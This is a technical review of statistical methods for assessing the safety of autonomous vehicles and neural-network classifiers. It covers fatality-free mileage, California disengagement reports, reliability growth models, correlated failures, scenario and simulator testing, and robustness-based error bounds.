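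A large fleet cannot meet the standard. At Waymo's early 2026 pace of 17 million miles a month, cars as safe as human drivers would have a 95% chance of avoiding a death for only about eight days. Cars that were certain to be 100 times safer would keep that chance for a little over two years. If they drove all the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive each year, about 350 of those miles would still involve a death. Bishop and colleagues recognise this limit and recommend the method only for the early operation of ordinary road cars. They also note that some decision-makers care about how many accidents happen rather than whether any happen. Salako and Muhammad describe a version of the problem that allows a stated number of future failures.

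### After the first accident

A single accident caused by the design ends the fault-free argument. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage. When a product with a reputation for near-perfect design fails, its makers normally withdraw it and look for the fault. A repaired product then needs a new prior. The makers may instead show that the design was not to blame, so whether the fault-free argument survives can depend on who investigates the accident.

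Salako and Muhammad's theorem also covers records with failures. If the assessor has divided the possible failure probabilities into only two intervals, one failure reduces the worst-case chance of future success to zero, no matter how many successes are observed. The worst prior places all of the lower interval's prior probability on a failure probability of zero, which the observed failure rules out. The remaining prior probability can then be placed arbitrarily close to a failure probability of one, because the prior gives no weight to any lower failure probability that is still possible.

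After a death, a floor on the failure probability keeps the worst-case chance of avoiding further deaths above zero, but only slightly. With 90% confidence in the usual goal and the floor of 10⁻¹⁵, one death during the 69 million miles cuts the worst-case chance of no deaths in the next 69 million from 97% to about one in 1,800.

With a third interval, the assessor can still establish the claim after a failure if the top of the middle interval is low enough. If it is too high, no number of later successes is enough. Salako and Muhammad's software example aims for a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands, so this boundary must be no higher than about one in 4,600. With the boundary at one in 10,000, a single failure raises the total number of demands required from 46,861 to 52,320.

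## What can disengagement records support?

Deaths are too rare to show whether a car is improving from one month to the next, but disengagements are common. In a disengagement, control passes from the automated driving system to a human driver during testing. Waymo (2019) reported one for every 11,017 miles its cars drove in California in 2018. At the 2013 rate, human drivers have a fatal crash about once every 92 million miles. With hundreds of disengagements on record, an assessor can fit a curve to the falling rate and extend it to predict later rates.

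### What California has counted

Zhao and colleagues call a disengagement passive when the car detects a fault or a dangerous situation and hands over control, and active when the car detects nothing and the test driver steps in.

California required companies to report both kinds from 2014. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, each company filed a yearly report giving the road type, cause and initiator of each disengagement, and how far each car had driven each month. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) says the reports left out simulation, driving on private roads or in other states, and any service running under a deployment permit, the stage after testing. It also says the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

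California dropped this requirement in rules that took effect on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. The old definition covered only detected failures and takeovers required for safety, though, so companies had to judge which takeovers counted. The 4brad blog post *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* guessed that companies reporting more than about 2,000 miles per disengagement were trying to report only true safety events, and that the others might not be.

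Companies opposed expanding disengagement reporting and asked for a narrower measure, which the state adopted. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a report whenever a test driver takes over in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The report gives the time, cause and coordinates to about 11 metres. Companies must include every such failure, even if a simulation predicts it would have done no harm. The word "malfunction" still leaves some room for judgement, because a learned system can choose a dangerous manoeuvre while every component works as designed.

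Monthly reporting under California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) began on 26 August 2026 and also covers hard braking and miles driven. The new reports count a different event, so analysts cannot simply add them to the old series to extend the trend.

### Forecasting the next disengagement

In 2019, Zhao and colleagues tested trend forecasts on 51 months of Waymo's reports, which contained 528 disengagements. They used software reliability growth models, which engineers developed for conventional programs. These models treat a program as a collection of faults, each of which occasionally causes a failure. Engineers try to fix each fault after it causes a failure, so the gaps between failures tend to grow. A model estimates this growth from the gaps so far and gives a probability distribution for the next one.

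The models differ in how they expect improvement to slow down. Three of those in the study describe the failure rate *λ* after *t* miles with a simple curve:

$$\lambda_{\text{Goel–Okumoto}}=ab\,e^{-bt},\qquad \lambda_{\text{Musa–Okumoto}}=\frac{\lambda_0}{1+\lambda_0\phi t},\qquad \lambda_{\text{Duane}}=\alpha\beta\,t^{\beta-1}.$$

The other symbols are constants that the analyst estimates from the data. Goel–Okumoto assumes a finite number of faults that contribute equally to the rate, so the rate falls exponentially towards zero. In Musa–Okumoto, later fixes help less than earlier ones, and the rate falls more slowly. Duane is a power law in which the rate falls when *β* is below 1. The Littlewood model gives each fault its own rate, so the faults with the highest rates tend to be removed first. Littlewood–Verrall allows an individual fix to raise the rate, although the rate still tends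 to fall over time.

The plausibility of a model's assumptions has been a poor guide to how well it forecasts, and no model has proved accurate on every product. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran several models on the same data and scored each one. Their software, PETERS, contains eight models, and the paper shows results for the five above.

PETERS requires the miles between successive failures, but the study had only monthly totals. Zhao and colleagues therefore placed each month's disengagements at random points within that month's miles, and repeated this to see how much the results changed. With about ten disengagements a month, most of the individual gaps were randomly generated. This method removed any real clusters, such as several takeovers at one awkward junction on the same day.

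Later researchers had the date of every disengagement for each car. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes this data set, a cleaned version of California records from December 2017 to November 2019. Zheng et al. (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, report that the 2022 study that prepared it found reliability growth for some manufacturers. In their own analysis of California data, they widen the margins of error to allow for counts that vary more than a steady random process would produce.

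### Scoring and correcting the forecasts

After each disengagement, PETERS refits every model and forecasts the next gap. When that gap ends, the analyst records *u*, the probability the forecast gave to a gap no longer than the one observed. If the forecasts are well calibrated, half the *u* values fall below 0.5, a tenth fall below 0.1, and so on. If 70% of gaps are shorter than the predicted median, the model is too optimistic.

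Recalibration uses these past errors to correct the next forecast. Let *F*(*m*) be the probability that the model gives to a gap of at most *m* miles, and let *G*(*x*) be the fraction of its past *u* values that were no greater than *x*. The corrected probability is

$$F^*(m)=G\big(F(m)\big).$$

Suppose a model predicts a median of 10,000 miles to the next disengagement. In the past, half of all disengagements came within the distance to which the model had given a 35% chance of a disengagement. The corrected median is the distance to which it now gives a 35% chance. If the forecast is exponential, as it is for a constant failure rate, that distance is about 6,200 miles.

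Most of the models were consistently biased on Waymo's data. Goel–Okumoto was too optimistic, while Littlewood and Littlewood–Verrall were too pessimistic. Musa–Okumoto was the best calibrated at first. Recalibration greatly reduced the bias of most models and brought their forecasts closer together, although it made Musa–Okumoto slightly more pessimistic.

A model can have the right *u* values overall but be too optimistic in some months and too pessimistic in others, so good calibration does not make its forecasts informative. Zhao and colleagues therefore also compared models in pairs. For each gap, they divided the probability density one model gave to the observed distance by the density the other gave, then multiplied these ratios together. If one model gives 5% more density to each observed distance, the product reaches about 130 after 100 gaps. After the 400th disengagement, four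 of the recalibrated models were about equally accurate, and more accurate than recalibrated Goel–Okumoto.

The best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. A much simpler calculation falls in the same range. When failures occur at a constant rate, the median gap is about 0.69 times the average, so Waymo's 2018 average of 11,017 miles gives a median of about 7,600. The models add a tested estimate of how much the next gap may differ from that figure.

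Zhao and colleagues concluded that such forecasts can help plan tests. For example, a manager about to run 100,000 test miles could expect about nine disengagements and arrange enough staff to investigate them. They also stated that the forecasts are unsuitable for deciding whether a car is safe enough.

### Fewer disengagements, more danger

In 2020 Zhao and colleagues expanded on their objections to the safety claim. They accept that many disengagements are near misses from which engineers can learn a great deal, but they object to using the count as evidence of safety. Drivers take over unnecessarily when they don't trust the car in unfamiliar traffic or when the ride is uncomfortable. The driver and the car can also both miss a danger, and if luck prevents a crash, nothing is recorded.

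A steady level of such errors would distort the trend less, but as the car improves, drivers come to trust it, pay less attention and become slower to believe they need to step in. Suppose a car creates 10 hazardous situations per 100,000 miles and its driver catches 99% of them. An update halves the hazards to 5, and the driver, now less alert, catches 96%. Recorded disengagements fall from 9.9 to 4.8, while uncaught hazards double from 0.1 to 0.2.

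Some evidence suggests that automatic and manual disengagements follow different trends. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites an analysis of reports up to 2019 in which automatic disengagements fell with experience while manual ones stayed frequent. The explanation offered in that analysis was a continuing lack of trust in the cars. The drivers may equally have been right to step in, and the public reports can rarely show which explanation is correct. A study of the 2017 to 2021 reports found many of them too repetitive and lacking in detail to reconstruct what had happened.

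Publishing the disengagement count also gives companies a reason to reduce it in ways that don't make the car safer. In *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog used the 2025 reports to argue against a planned robotaxi service. According to the full headline, Nuro's cars could not go 700 miles without a person stepping in. The headline misreads an average of 646 miles per disengagement. If disengagements came at random, about a third of the gaps between them would exceed 700 miles. A company that tells its test drivers to take over at the first doubt risks headlines like this one. The incentive remains under the new rules, because a company applying to extend its driverless testing must report a year of system failures.

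### When an update breaks the trend

Even if every hazard were counted correctly, a falling trend would not mean that every update is an improvement. The forecast that matters for safety is the one made just after the latest update, but if that update raised the failure rate, the forecast will not change until the next failure. Zhao and colleagues think an argument that every update makes the car safer could solve this problem, but that argument is still missing.

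Waymo's later reports contain a break of this kind. In the year to November 2020, its cars averaged 29,945 miles per disengagement (Crowe, 2021, *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*). The following year they had 292 disengagements in 2.3 million miles, or about one every 8,000 miles, according to the Los Angeles news site dot.LA. Waymo attributed the change to its new Jaguar-based cars, and 4brad suggested that a move from Silicon Valley to the harder streets of San Francisco might also have contributed. In 2025 the average was 19,234 miles, still below the 2020 average.

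This shows how wrong a forecast fitted to the earlier years could have been. Waymo's cars didn't necessarily become more dangerous in 2021, because, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out, a disengagement rate reflects test conditions as well as the system.

The break was easy to see because Waymo had about 24 disengagements a month in 2021, when the old trend predicted about six at that mileage. A similar break in the fatality rate could take much longer to detect. If an update made a car ten times as deadly, raising its fatality rate from a tenth of the 2013 human rate to the full human rate, the car would still drive an average of 92 million miles before the next fatal mile. The disengagement count might not rise in the meantime, because drivers may not notice the new errors.

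### Using a forecast as a prior belief

Zhao and colleagues do allow one use of the trend in a safety argument, as the source of the prior belief for conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor would use the forecast to set her prior confidence that the latest version meets some goal, then update it with the miles driven by that version. They call this an appropriate use of past trends, but it has requirements that the public records don't meet.

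The model would need a series of hazardous situations caused by the car. To get this from a list of takeovers, someone would have to remove the unnecessary interventions and add the dangers that neither car nor driver recognised, perhaps by searching sensor recordings. Zhao and colleagues think better monitoring and log analysis could make this possible. The cleaning behind the 2017 to 2019 data set made the reports usable for statistics, but the reports still omit hazards that nobody noticed. California's new reports should contain fewer routine takeovers, but they will include unnoticed hazards only where the car braked hard.

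The forecasts would also have to be reliable at high levels of confidence. About one in 100 forecasts made with 99% confidence should prove wrong, and checking this takes a long record. With five errors in 528 forecasts, the true error rate could still be as high as 2% (at 95% classical confidence). The errors that matter are surprisingly short gaps between events. For a car that averages 11,017 miles between events, the shortest 1% of gaps are under about 110 miles, and monthly totals are too coarse to measure distances that small.

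Forecasts made just after an update need to be checked separately, and there are fewer of them. A company that updated its cars once a month would have about 51 such forecasts in 51 months. Even if none proved wrong, they would support a confidence level of about 94%. That is enough for the 90% prior confidence in the fatality example but well short of 99%.

Another difficulty is that the prior belief concerns a failure rate, but the analyst can observe only the distance to the next failure and has to convert one into the other without introducing optimism. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers had rarely checked growth models at such high confidence levels, and nobody appears to have done so since for hazards cleaned in this way.

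If someone did, the result would best support modest claims. One hazard in 11,017 miles is close to the goal of 10⁻⁴ per mile in the earlier example of a vehicle in a restricted area. The goal for fatalities is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. To show that a vehicle meets it, the assessor would also need evidence that fewer than one hazard in 830,000 ends in a death, which a record of disengagements cannot provide.

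## What if the miles are not alike or not independent?

The Bernoulli model gives every mile the same failure probability, although the chance of failure differs between an empty motorway and a wet junction at night. The model still holds exactly if the conditions of each mile come at random from one fixed operational profile, independently of the mile before. Its failure probability is then the weighted average over the conditions. The model goes wrong when test cars meet a different mix of conditions from cars in service, or when outcomes are correlated, so that a failure on one mile changes the probability of failure on the next.

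### The same car in a different mix

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects to assessments that count miles without recording the conditions in which cars drove them. The paper calls these black-box assessments. Its white-box alternative gives each operating condition *i* its own failure probability per mile, *X*ᵢ, and its own share of the driving, *W*ᵢ:

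$$X=\sum_i W_i X_i.$$

The assessor is unsure of both the failure probabilities and the share of miles driven in each condition, so both need priors. Popov uses a beta distribution for each failure probability. Beta(2, 299), for example, has a mean of 2/301 and works roughly as if the assessor had already seen two accidents and 299 clean miles. After *N* test miles with *r* accidents, Beta(*α*, *β*) becomes Beta(*α* + *r*, *β* + *N* − *r*). The shares have a Dirichlet prior, whose parameters act as imaginary miles in each condition (10, 10, 40, 30 and 10 in the example). The assessor adds the real miles to these.

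In the main example, which Popov describes as contrived, five cars drive 100 miles each without an accident.

| Condition | Prior | Clean test miles | Expected accidents per 1,000 miles, before and after | Expected share of driving, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(2, 299) | 127 | 6.6, then 4.7 | 10%, then 23% |
| 2 | Beta(2, 800) | 123 | 2.5, then 2.2 | 10%, then 22% |
| 3 | Beta(2, 1500) | 109 | 1.3, then 1.2 | 40%, then 25% |
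| 4 | Beta(2, 1000) | 76 | 2.0, then 1.9 | 30%, then 18% |
| 5 | Beta(1, 400) | 65 | 2.5, then 2.1 | 10%, then 12.5% |

Weighting each condition's accident rate by its share of the miles gives an overall forecast of 2.29 accidents per 1,000 miles before the test and 2.45 after it. The forecast rose even though the test had no accidents, because the cars did a quarter of their driving in the worst condition, where the assessor had expected a tenth. The model therefore predicts that future cars will drive there more often too. That shift alone would raise the forecast to 3.06, but the accident-free miles lowered the estimated rate in every condition, which brings the forecast down to 2.45. A black-box model with the same overall prior does not account for the shift, so its forecast falls to about 2.0.

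Which forecast is better depends on why the cars drove where they did. If the 500 miles reflect where customers take them, the warning is sound. If engineers chose hard roads, the test miles are no evidence about future use, so the assessor should not update the shares, and the forecast falls to 1.95. Popov warns that test and service profiles can differ, but the update in the example treats them as the same.

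With the shares held fixed, the white-box model also shows where test miles lower the forecast most. Driving all 500 clean miles in condition 1 would lower the forecast to 1.88, while driving them in condition 3, the easiest, would lower it only to 2.16. A black-box model would give the same forecast for both tests.

Popov also considers a fleet with two accidents, one each in conditions 1 and 2, which raises the white-box forecast to 3.22. The paper reports that the black-box forecast is still better than the prior, but its black-box figures for two accidents are the same as those for none. The prior implied about 1.1 accidents in 500 miles, so observing two should make the black-box forecast worse as well.

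### What conservative inference guarantees

Popov then compares both models with CBI. The table gives confidence in three claimed bounds after the 500 clean miles. The "recalculated" column gives the correct worst case for an assessor who holds all three beliefs in the second column.

| Claimed bound per mile | Before driving | CBI, as published | CBI, recalculated | Black-box, full prior | White-box |
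|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| 0.002 | 41% | 54% | 45% | 56% | 36% |
| 0.003 | 82% | 93% | 86% | 91% | 76% |

The published CBI figures for the two looser bounds are too high. Their calculation places all the prior probability of meeting the bound at the single value 0.001, although most of it belongs between 0.001 and the bound. This is why one of them exceeds the black-box figure, which a true worst case could not do. The main finding was that CBI, a method designed for caution, gave a more favourable answer than an ordinary Bayesian calculation. This still holds, because the recalculated figures are also above the white-box ones.

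Salako and Muhammad reply that CBI's guarantee holds only for the same evidence and the same statistical model, but the white-box calculation used more detailed evidence and a different model. They argue that CBI's results would also have been conservative in this case if it had accounted for the operating conditions.

They don't carry out that calculation, but a simple version is short. Suppose the assessor knows the share *w*ᵢ of future miles in each condition, and the cars have driven *n*ᵢ clean test miles there. Her only belief is still that the overall failure probability meets the goal *ε* with confidence *θ*. The ratio *m*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ/*w*ᵢ is the distance of ordinary driving that would have included that many miles in the condition. An unsafe car is most likely to have a clean record if all its risk lies in the condition with the smallest ratio. A safe car is least likely to have one if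 all its risk lies where the ratio is largest. The worst-case odds are therefore

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\approx\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\,\exp\!\left(p\,m_{\min}-\varepsilon\,m_{\max}\right).$$

If the test miles match the operational profile, every ratio equals *n* and the result reduces to the earlier formula. Suppose instead that snow makes up 2% of future driving but only 0.5% of the test. In the fatality example with 90% prior confidence, the distance needed for 95% confidence rises from 69 million miles to 286 million. If the test includes no miles in snow, no distance is enough to reach 95% confidence, and each extra mile in other conditions slightly lowers the worst-case confidence. In Popov's example, if the shares are fixed at their prior averages, the worst-case confidence in a bound of 0.001 falls from 2.8% to 1.0%, which is below the white-box figure.

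The reply is therefore correct, but the repaired method is far more demanding, because all of a car's danger could lie in the condition that its developers tested least. The assessor could make the method less demanding by stating a belief that links the conditions, since a car that handles rain well is probably not very bad in sleet. Neither of the compared models links the conditions reasonably. In the white-box model, miles in one condition provide no information about another. As Popov points out, the black-box model in effect treats each mile as if the car had driven it in every condition at once. The paper suggests copulas, functions that tie separate distributions together, but leaves open how an assessor would choose one.

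Applying any of this to a real fleet requires miles and accidents recorded by condition. Popov knew of no public data in that form.

### When a condition is rare

Splitting a record by condition leaves little evidence about rare conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a pedestrian detector on a public set of driving images. The detector found 65% of the 24,650 people in the images and 65% of those in clear daylight, but only five of the 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. With so few people in those conditions, the detector's performance there hardly affects the overall figure.

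The method gives each situation its own beta distribution, with a prior equivalent to two imaginary observations, and weights the situations by how often they occur. The overall estimate stays at 65%, but its measure of uncertainty is 21 times as large as the pooled estimate's. Much of the difference comes from situations with little data. The separate distributions help an engineer see whether a situation needs a better detector or just more tests.

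The benefit depends on labelling the conditions correctly. To imitate a faulty weather classifier, Herd and colleagues moved some clear-day results into the fog group. By their formula, moving 1% of the clear-day results would raise the estimate for fog from 25% to about 51%. They define uncertainty as 2/(*N* + 2) for *N* observations, so it would fall from 0.083 to 0.030 while the estimate doubled. This contradicts their statement that uncertainty increases as mislabelled results accumulate, and it means the wrong estimate would appear more precise.

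They also count each person as an independent trial. People in the same foggy image share the same light and camera, so 22 people may amount to far fewer than 22 independent tests.

### When one failure makes another likely

Miles can be linked in the same way. A corrupted internal state may cause one error after another, or a car may stay for an hour in the kind of traffic it handles badly. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor state how much she doubts independence instead of assuming it outright. They use the Klotz model, which adds one quantity to the Bernoulli model: *λ*, the probability that a failure is followed immediately by another. Outcomes are independent if *λ* equals the failure probability *x*, and failures cluster if it is larger. The chance of *n* clean miles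 is

$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}\approx e^{-(1-\lambda)xn}\quad\text{for small }x\text{ and }\lambda<1.$$

If *λ* is 0.5, failures come in runs that average two miles, and a clean record gives about as much evidence as a record half as long would if the miles were independent. If *λ* is 1, the car fails on every mile or on none, and the chance of a clean record is 1 − *x* however long the test is.

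Their first study covered a protection system with a claimed bound of one failure in 10,000 demands. The assessor had a complete prior for the failure probability, a 5% doubt that failures might cluster, and a 5% doubt that they might tend to alternate with successes. As tests without failures accumulated, her worst-case confidence rose, reached a peak and then fell towards zero. The doubt about alternation made no visible difference, because a long run without failures is evidence against it.

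Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the analysis to partial prior beliefs and to records with failures. Write *δ* for the assessor's probability that failures cluster, and suppose it is no larger than 1 − *θ*. For a clean record, the worst prior puts all of *δ* on a car just above the claimed bound with *λ* = 1. Ignoring alternation, the worst-case confidence is

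$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta-\delta)(1-p)^n+\delta(1-p)}.$$

The last term in the denominator doesn't shrink as the miles accumulate. The numerator does, because even a car that meets its goal will eventually have a fatality. Applied to the fatality example with 90% prior confidence, the formula gives these results:

| Doubt that failures are independent | Fatality-free miles for 95% confidence | Highest worst-case confidence | Miles at the peak |
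|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 million | Approaches 100% | No peak |
| 1% | 82 million | 98.8% | 623 million |
| 4% | 207 million | 95.5% | 459 million |
| 5% | No distance is enough | 94.5% | 422 million |

The car described by the last term is absurd if taken literally. There is about a 1 in 92 million chance that it kills someone on every mile it ever drives, and otherwise it never kills anyone. Salako and Zhao take it to represent more ordinary explanations for a record with no failures. The tests may have been unusually easy, or the method for judging them may miss failures. More tests of the same kind would not expose either problem. Missed failures are a serious worry for a simulator or a classifier, but less so for road deaths, which are hard to overlook.

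An upper limit on *λ* removes most of the difficulty. Suppose the assessor with a 5% doubt is also sure that *λ* is at most 0.5, so that no more than half of fatal miles are immediately followed by another. She then needs 97 million miles, and further clean driving keeps raising her confidence. In this example, ruling out runs of fatal miles that average 100 miles or more is enough to stop her confidence from eventually falling.

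A system that may be fault-free also avoids the decline, since a fault-free system could produce a failure-free record of any length. With a goal of zero failures, the worst-case confidence levels off at *θ*/(*θ* + (1 − *p*)*δ*), which is about 93% for *θ* = 70% and *δ* = 5%. This may help with a simple safety monitor, but not with learned driving software.

Surprisingly, a few failures can also help. A failure followed by a long run of successes proves that *λ* is not 1, and the worst-case confidence can then approach 100%. Getting close to 100% takes many more miles than a failure-free record would need under independence, and even more if the failures were consecutive. Prior confidence also has to be strong enough. If the failures were isolated and the assessor's belief in clustering is at least as strong as her belief in the goal, the worst-case confidence stays at zero permanently.

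### When independence is a good enough assumption

Salako and Muhammad repeated the exercise for a classifier, using a Markov chain in which the chances of a correct answer, a false alarm or a miss depend on the previous outcome. The goal was an error probability of 1 in 10,000 and the claimed bound was 1 in 100. With full confidence that outcomes were independent, worst-case confidence in the bound rose steadily as the record without errors lengthened. With any doubt about independence, it rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. They suggest that one cause is persistent operating conditions, because even a poor classifier can succeed many times in a row during a long easy stretch.

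In both models, the simple calculation holds up for longer if the assessor is more confident in the goal and has less doubt about independence. In the fatality example, a doubt of 1% adds only 13 million miles, and the worst-case confidence then stays above 95% until about 14 billion miles, about 50 times Waymo's driverless total. The eventual decline therefore matters little in practice for fatalities. The ceiling matters more, because a doubt of about 4.5% is enough to make 95% confidence unattainable.

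The Klotz model links each outcome only to the previous one and keeps the same probabilities throughout, so it cannot represent seasons, software updates or a route that gets harder every evening.

### Scenarios instead of miles

Most developers test the car in chosen situations, usually in simulation, rather than trying to prove safety by accumulating miles. One such situation is another vehicle cutting in at close range. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) asks what can be inferred from such tests about the risk that remains. It defines the failure probability per scenario as the chance that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from real operation. This probability is again a weighted sum, with types of scenario in place of road conditions.

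To get this probability, the assessor needs to know how often each type of scenario occurs on the road, not just how many scenarios the tests covered. Within a type, testers usually pick the hardest cases, so she also has to weight each result by how common that case is in traffic compared with the test. Popov makes the related objection that, without statistical confidence, an assessor cannot translate a claim based on scenario tests into expected losses, including deaths.

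Scenario tests may still be the better way to find faults. Zhao and colleagues compare the two approaches for a car with a single fault, which makes it fail in a proportion *q* of real scenarios. They assume that testers fix the fault once they see it and break nothing else. After *t* scenarios met at random on the road, the expected failure probability is *q*(1 − *q*)ᵗ. If *t*ᵢ chosen tests of type *i* each reveal the fault with probability *d*ᵢ, it is

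$$q\prod_i(1-d_i)^{t_i}.$$

If the fault is equally easy to find in every type, chosen tests do better exactly when each has a higher chance of revealing it than a random scenario has. If the fault affects only one type, the result depends on how common that type is. Suppose testers divide 10,000 tests equally among 100 types, and the fault appears in 1% of the cases within one of them. They have a 63% chance of finding it. If that type makes up 0.1% of real scenarios, 10,000 random ones would reveal the fault only about 10% of the time. If it makes up 10%, the fault causes one failure in every 1,000 real scenarios. Random scenarios would almost certainly reveal it, while the chosen tests would still have a 37% chance of missing it. (The paper's sentence on this last case says that chosen tests leave the lower failure probability, but its inequality shows the higher one.)

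The number of faults found is also a poor measure of how much safer the system has become. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years. For a retrained network, the assumption that a fix removes a fault without introducing new ones is doubtful.

### From the simulator to the road

Simulated results count as evidence about the road only if the failure rate in simulation is linked to the failure rate on the road. Zhao and colleagues propose a check they call risk estimation fidelity. A simulator passes if its estimate of the failure probability is within a stated tolerance of the estimate from real tests, with a stated confidence.

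In one illustration, a failure is a near miss, and the simulator passes if there is 95% confidence that its near-miss rate is within two percentage points of the rate on the road. The car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%), which gives only 83% confidence. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises this to 91%. The developers then improve the simulator, which now gives 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios and just meets the 95% requirement. A run of 50,000 simulated scenarios puts the simulator's near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%.

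That narrow range describes the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone are consistent with anything from about 1.8% to 5.0%, and further simulation cannot narrow that range without independent reasons to trust the simulator. Adjusting the simulator until it agrees with one small sample may also fit it to chance features of that sample. Comparing the simulator with the road sample is almost useless for checking rare events such as deaths, because 500 road scenarios will contain none and would match even a simulator that cannot produce them.

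Zhao and colleagues acknowledge these limits for small samples and rare failures. They would use evidence about the simulator's physical models and development to support a prior belief that the road failure rate is no worse than the simulated one. They could then apply the earlier method for comparing two software versions, with simulated miles in place of the old version's. Its results suggest that, with 90% confidence that the car meets its goal in simulation and 95% confidence in the comparison, the car would still need to drive 20 million miles on real roads after a billion fatality-free simulated miles.

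## Can robustness checks and operational data bound a classifier's error?

The calculations so far took the assessor's prior confidence as given. For a classifier, one possible source of that confidence is a robustness check, which tests whether the classifier keeps its answer when an input changes slightly. To turn such checks into a bound on the misclassification probability, the assessor must also know whether the answers are correct and how often each kind of input occurs in use.

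### Robust is not the same as correct

A classifier is robust at an input if it gives the same label to every input within a small distance of it. For images, researchers often measure distance as the largest change in any single pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The images within a given distance of one image form a "ball". A ball of radius 0.1 contains every image made by changing each pixel by up to 0.1.

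*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) shows that robustness alone cannot support a reliability claim, because a network that labels every image "dog" is perfectly robust but useless. The claim requires astuteness, which means giving the correct label throughout the ball around an input. An assessor can check this only if she knows the true label of every image in the ball, including images nobody has looked at.

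Their answer relies on a measurement in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020). In MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits, the closest two training images with different labels are 0.737 apart, and robustness tests typically use balls of radius 0.1. In CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs, the closest two are 0.212 apart and the typical radius is 0.031. If images of different classes are always at least 2*r* apart, balls of radius less than *r* around them cannot overlap, so everything in a ball can take the label of its centre.

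The margin between *r* and the radius used in robustness tests is narrower than the later papers state. Zhao and colleagues write that *r* is usually three to seven times that radius, but the ratio applies to the full distance between classes, 2*r*. Yang and colleagues warn that a finite data set cannot show that the classes are separate everywhere. The smallest distance in a sample can shrink but not grow as data are added, so an estimate of *r* from existing images tends to be too large. In the same study, a set of house-number photographs included a duplicated image with conflicting labels.

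### From verified regions to a prior belief

In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to turn robustness checks into a partial prior belief about a classifier's error. A formal verification tool proves that the network's answer stays the same throughout a ball around each labelled input. The assessor calculates *ε*, the share of the operational profile that lies outside all the balls, and treats every input there as a possible error. If the classifier is right everywhere inside the balls, its misclassification probability is at most *ε*.

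She can't be certain of this, because the tool may have a bug and some neighbours may have a different true label from the centre. Given these doubts, she has confidence *θ* that the misclassification probability is at most *ε*. This belief has the same form as the one about a car's engineering goal, and conservative Bayesian inference can combine it with evidence of failure-free operation in the same way.

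Suppose the verified balls cover 99.9% of the profile and the assessor has 90% confidence in the argument. To be 95% sure that the classifier errs on at most 1 input in 100, she needs 83 correct classifications in a row, compared with 299 in the classical calculation. No record, however long, can support a claim of 1 in 1,000 or stricter, because the balls leave 1 in 1,000 of the profile uncovered and the argument can't rule out errors there.

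The paper calls *ε* a lower bound on the error, but its formula correctly gives an upper bound. It also tacitly assumes that the network classifies each centre correctly. If the network misclassifies a centre, it misclassifies every image in the verified ball around it, so the assessor has to check the centres first and exclude any that are misclassified.

### How much of image space do small balls cover?

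Zhao and colleagues illustrate the argument with inputs on a line and a uniform operational profile, in which every point is equally likely. Coverage is easy there, since five balls of radius 0.1 cover the line from 0 to 1. Two dimensions require 25 balls, and MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, require 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸.

Now suppose a tool has verified a ball of radius 0.1 around each of the 60,000 MNIST training images. Each ball spans at most 0.2 in every dimension, so under a uniform profile the covered share is at most

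$$60{,}000\times 0.2^{784}\approx 10^{-543}.$$

The uncovered share *ε* is then practically 1, and the prior belief is that the classifier errs at most all the time.

Even with a radius of 0.37, about the most that the separation between digits allows, the balls cover less than 10⁻⁹⁷ of the space. To cover half the space, 60,000 balls would each need a radius of at least 0.49. Balls around different digits would then overlap, and some images would have two labels.

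### What a realistic profile changes

Almost every image drawn from a uniform profile is meaningless static that no camera or scanner would produce. Real inputs occupy a tiny part of the space, so the verified balls could still cover them well despite their tiny volume. The relevant measure is the probability that the next real input falls inside a verified ball.

With pixel distances, new images may still rarely fall close to known ones. Moving a handwritten digit one pixel sideways usually turns some black pixels nearly white, which puts the new image well outside a ball of radius 0.37 around the old one. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes a more serious problem, which it calls misalignment, in which an image can lie closer to one from another class than to its own class. Separation between classes does not guarantee that a new image will be near a known one of the same class.

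An assessor can measure coverage by collecting fresh operational images and counting how many fall inside the balls. If she collects 3,000 and all of them do, she has 95% classical confidence that the uncovered share is below about 1 in 1,000. But if someone labelled those images and the classifier got them all right, she would have the same confidence in the same bound on its error, without any verification. Using robustness evidence this way avoids labelling the new images but does not reduce the number of operational inputs she needs.

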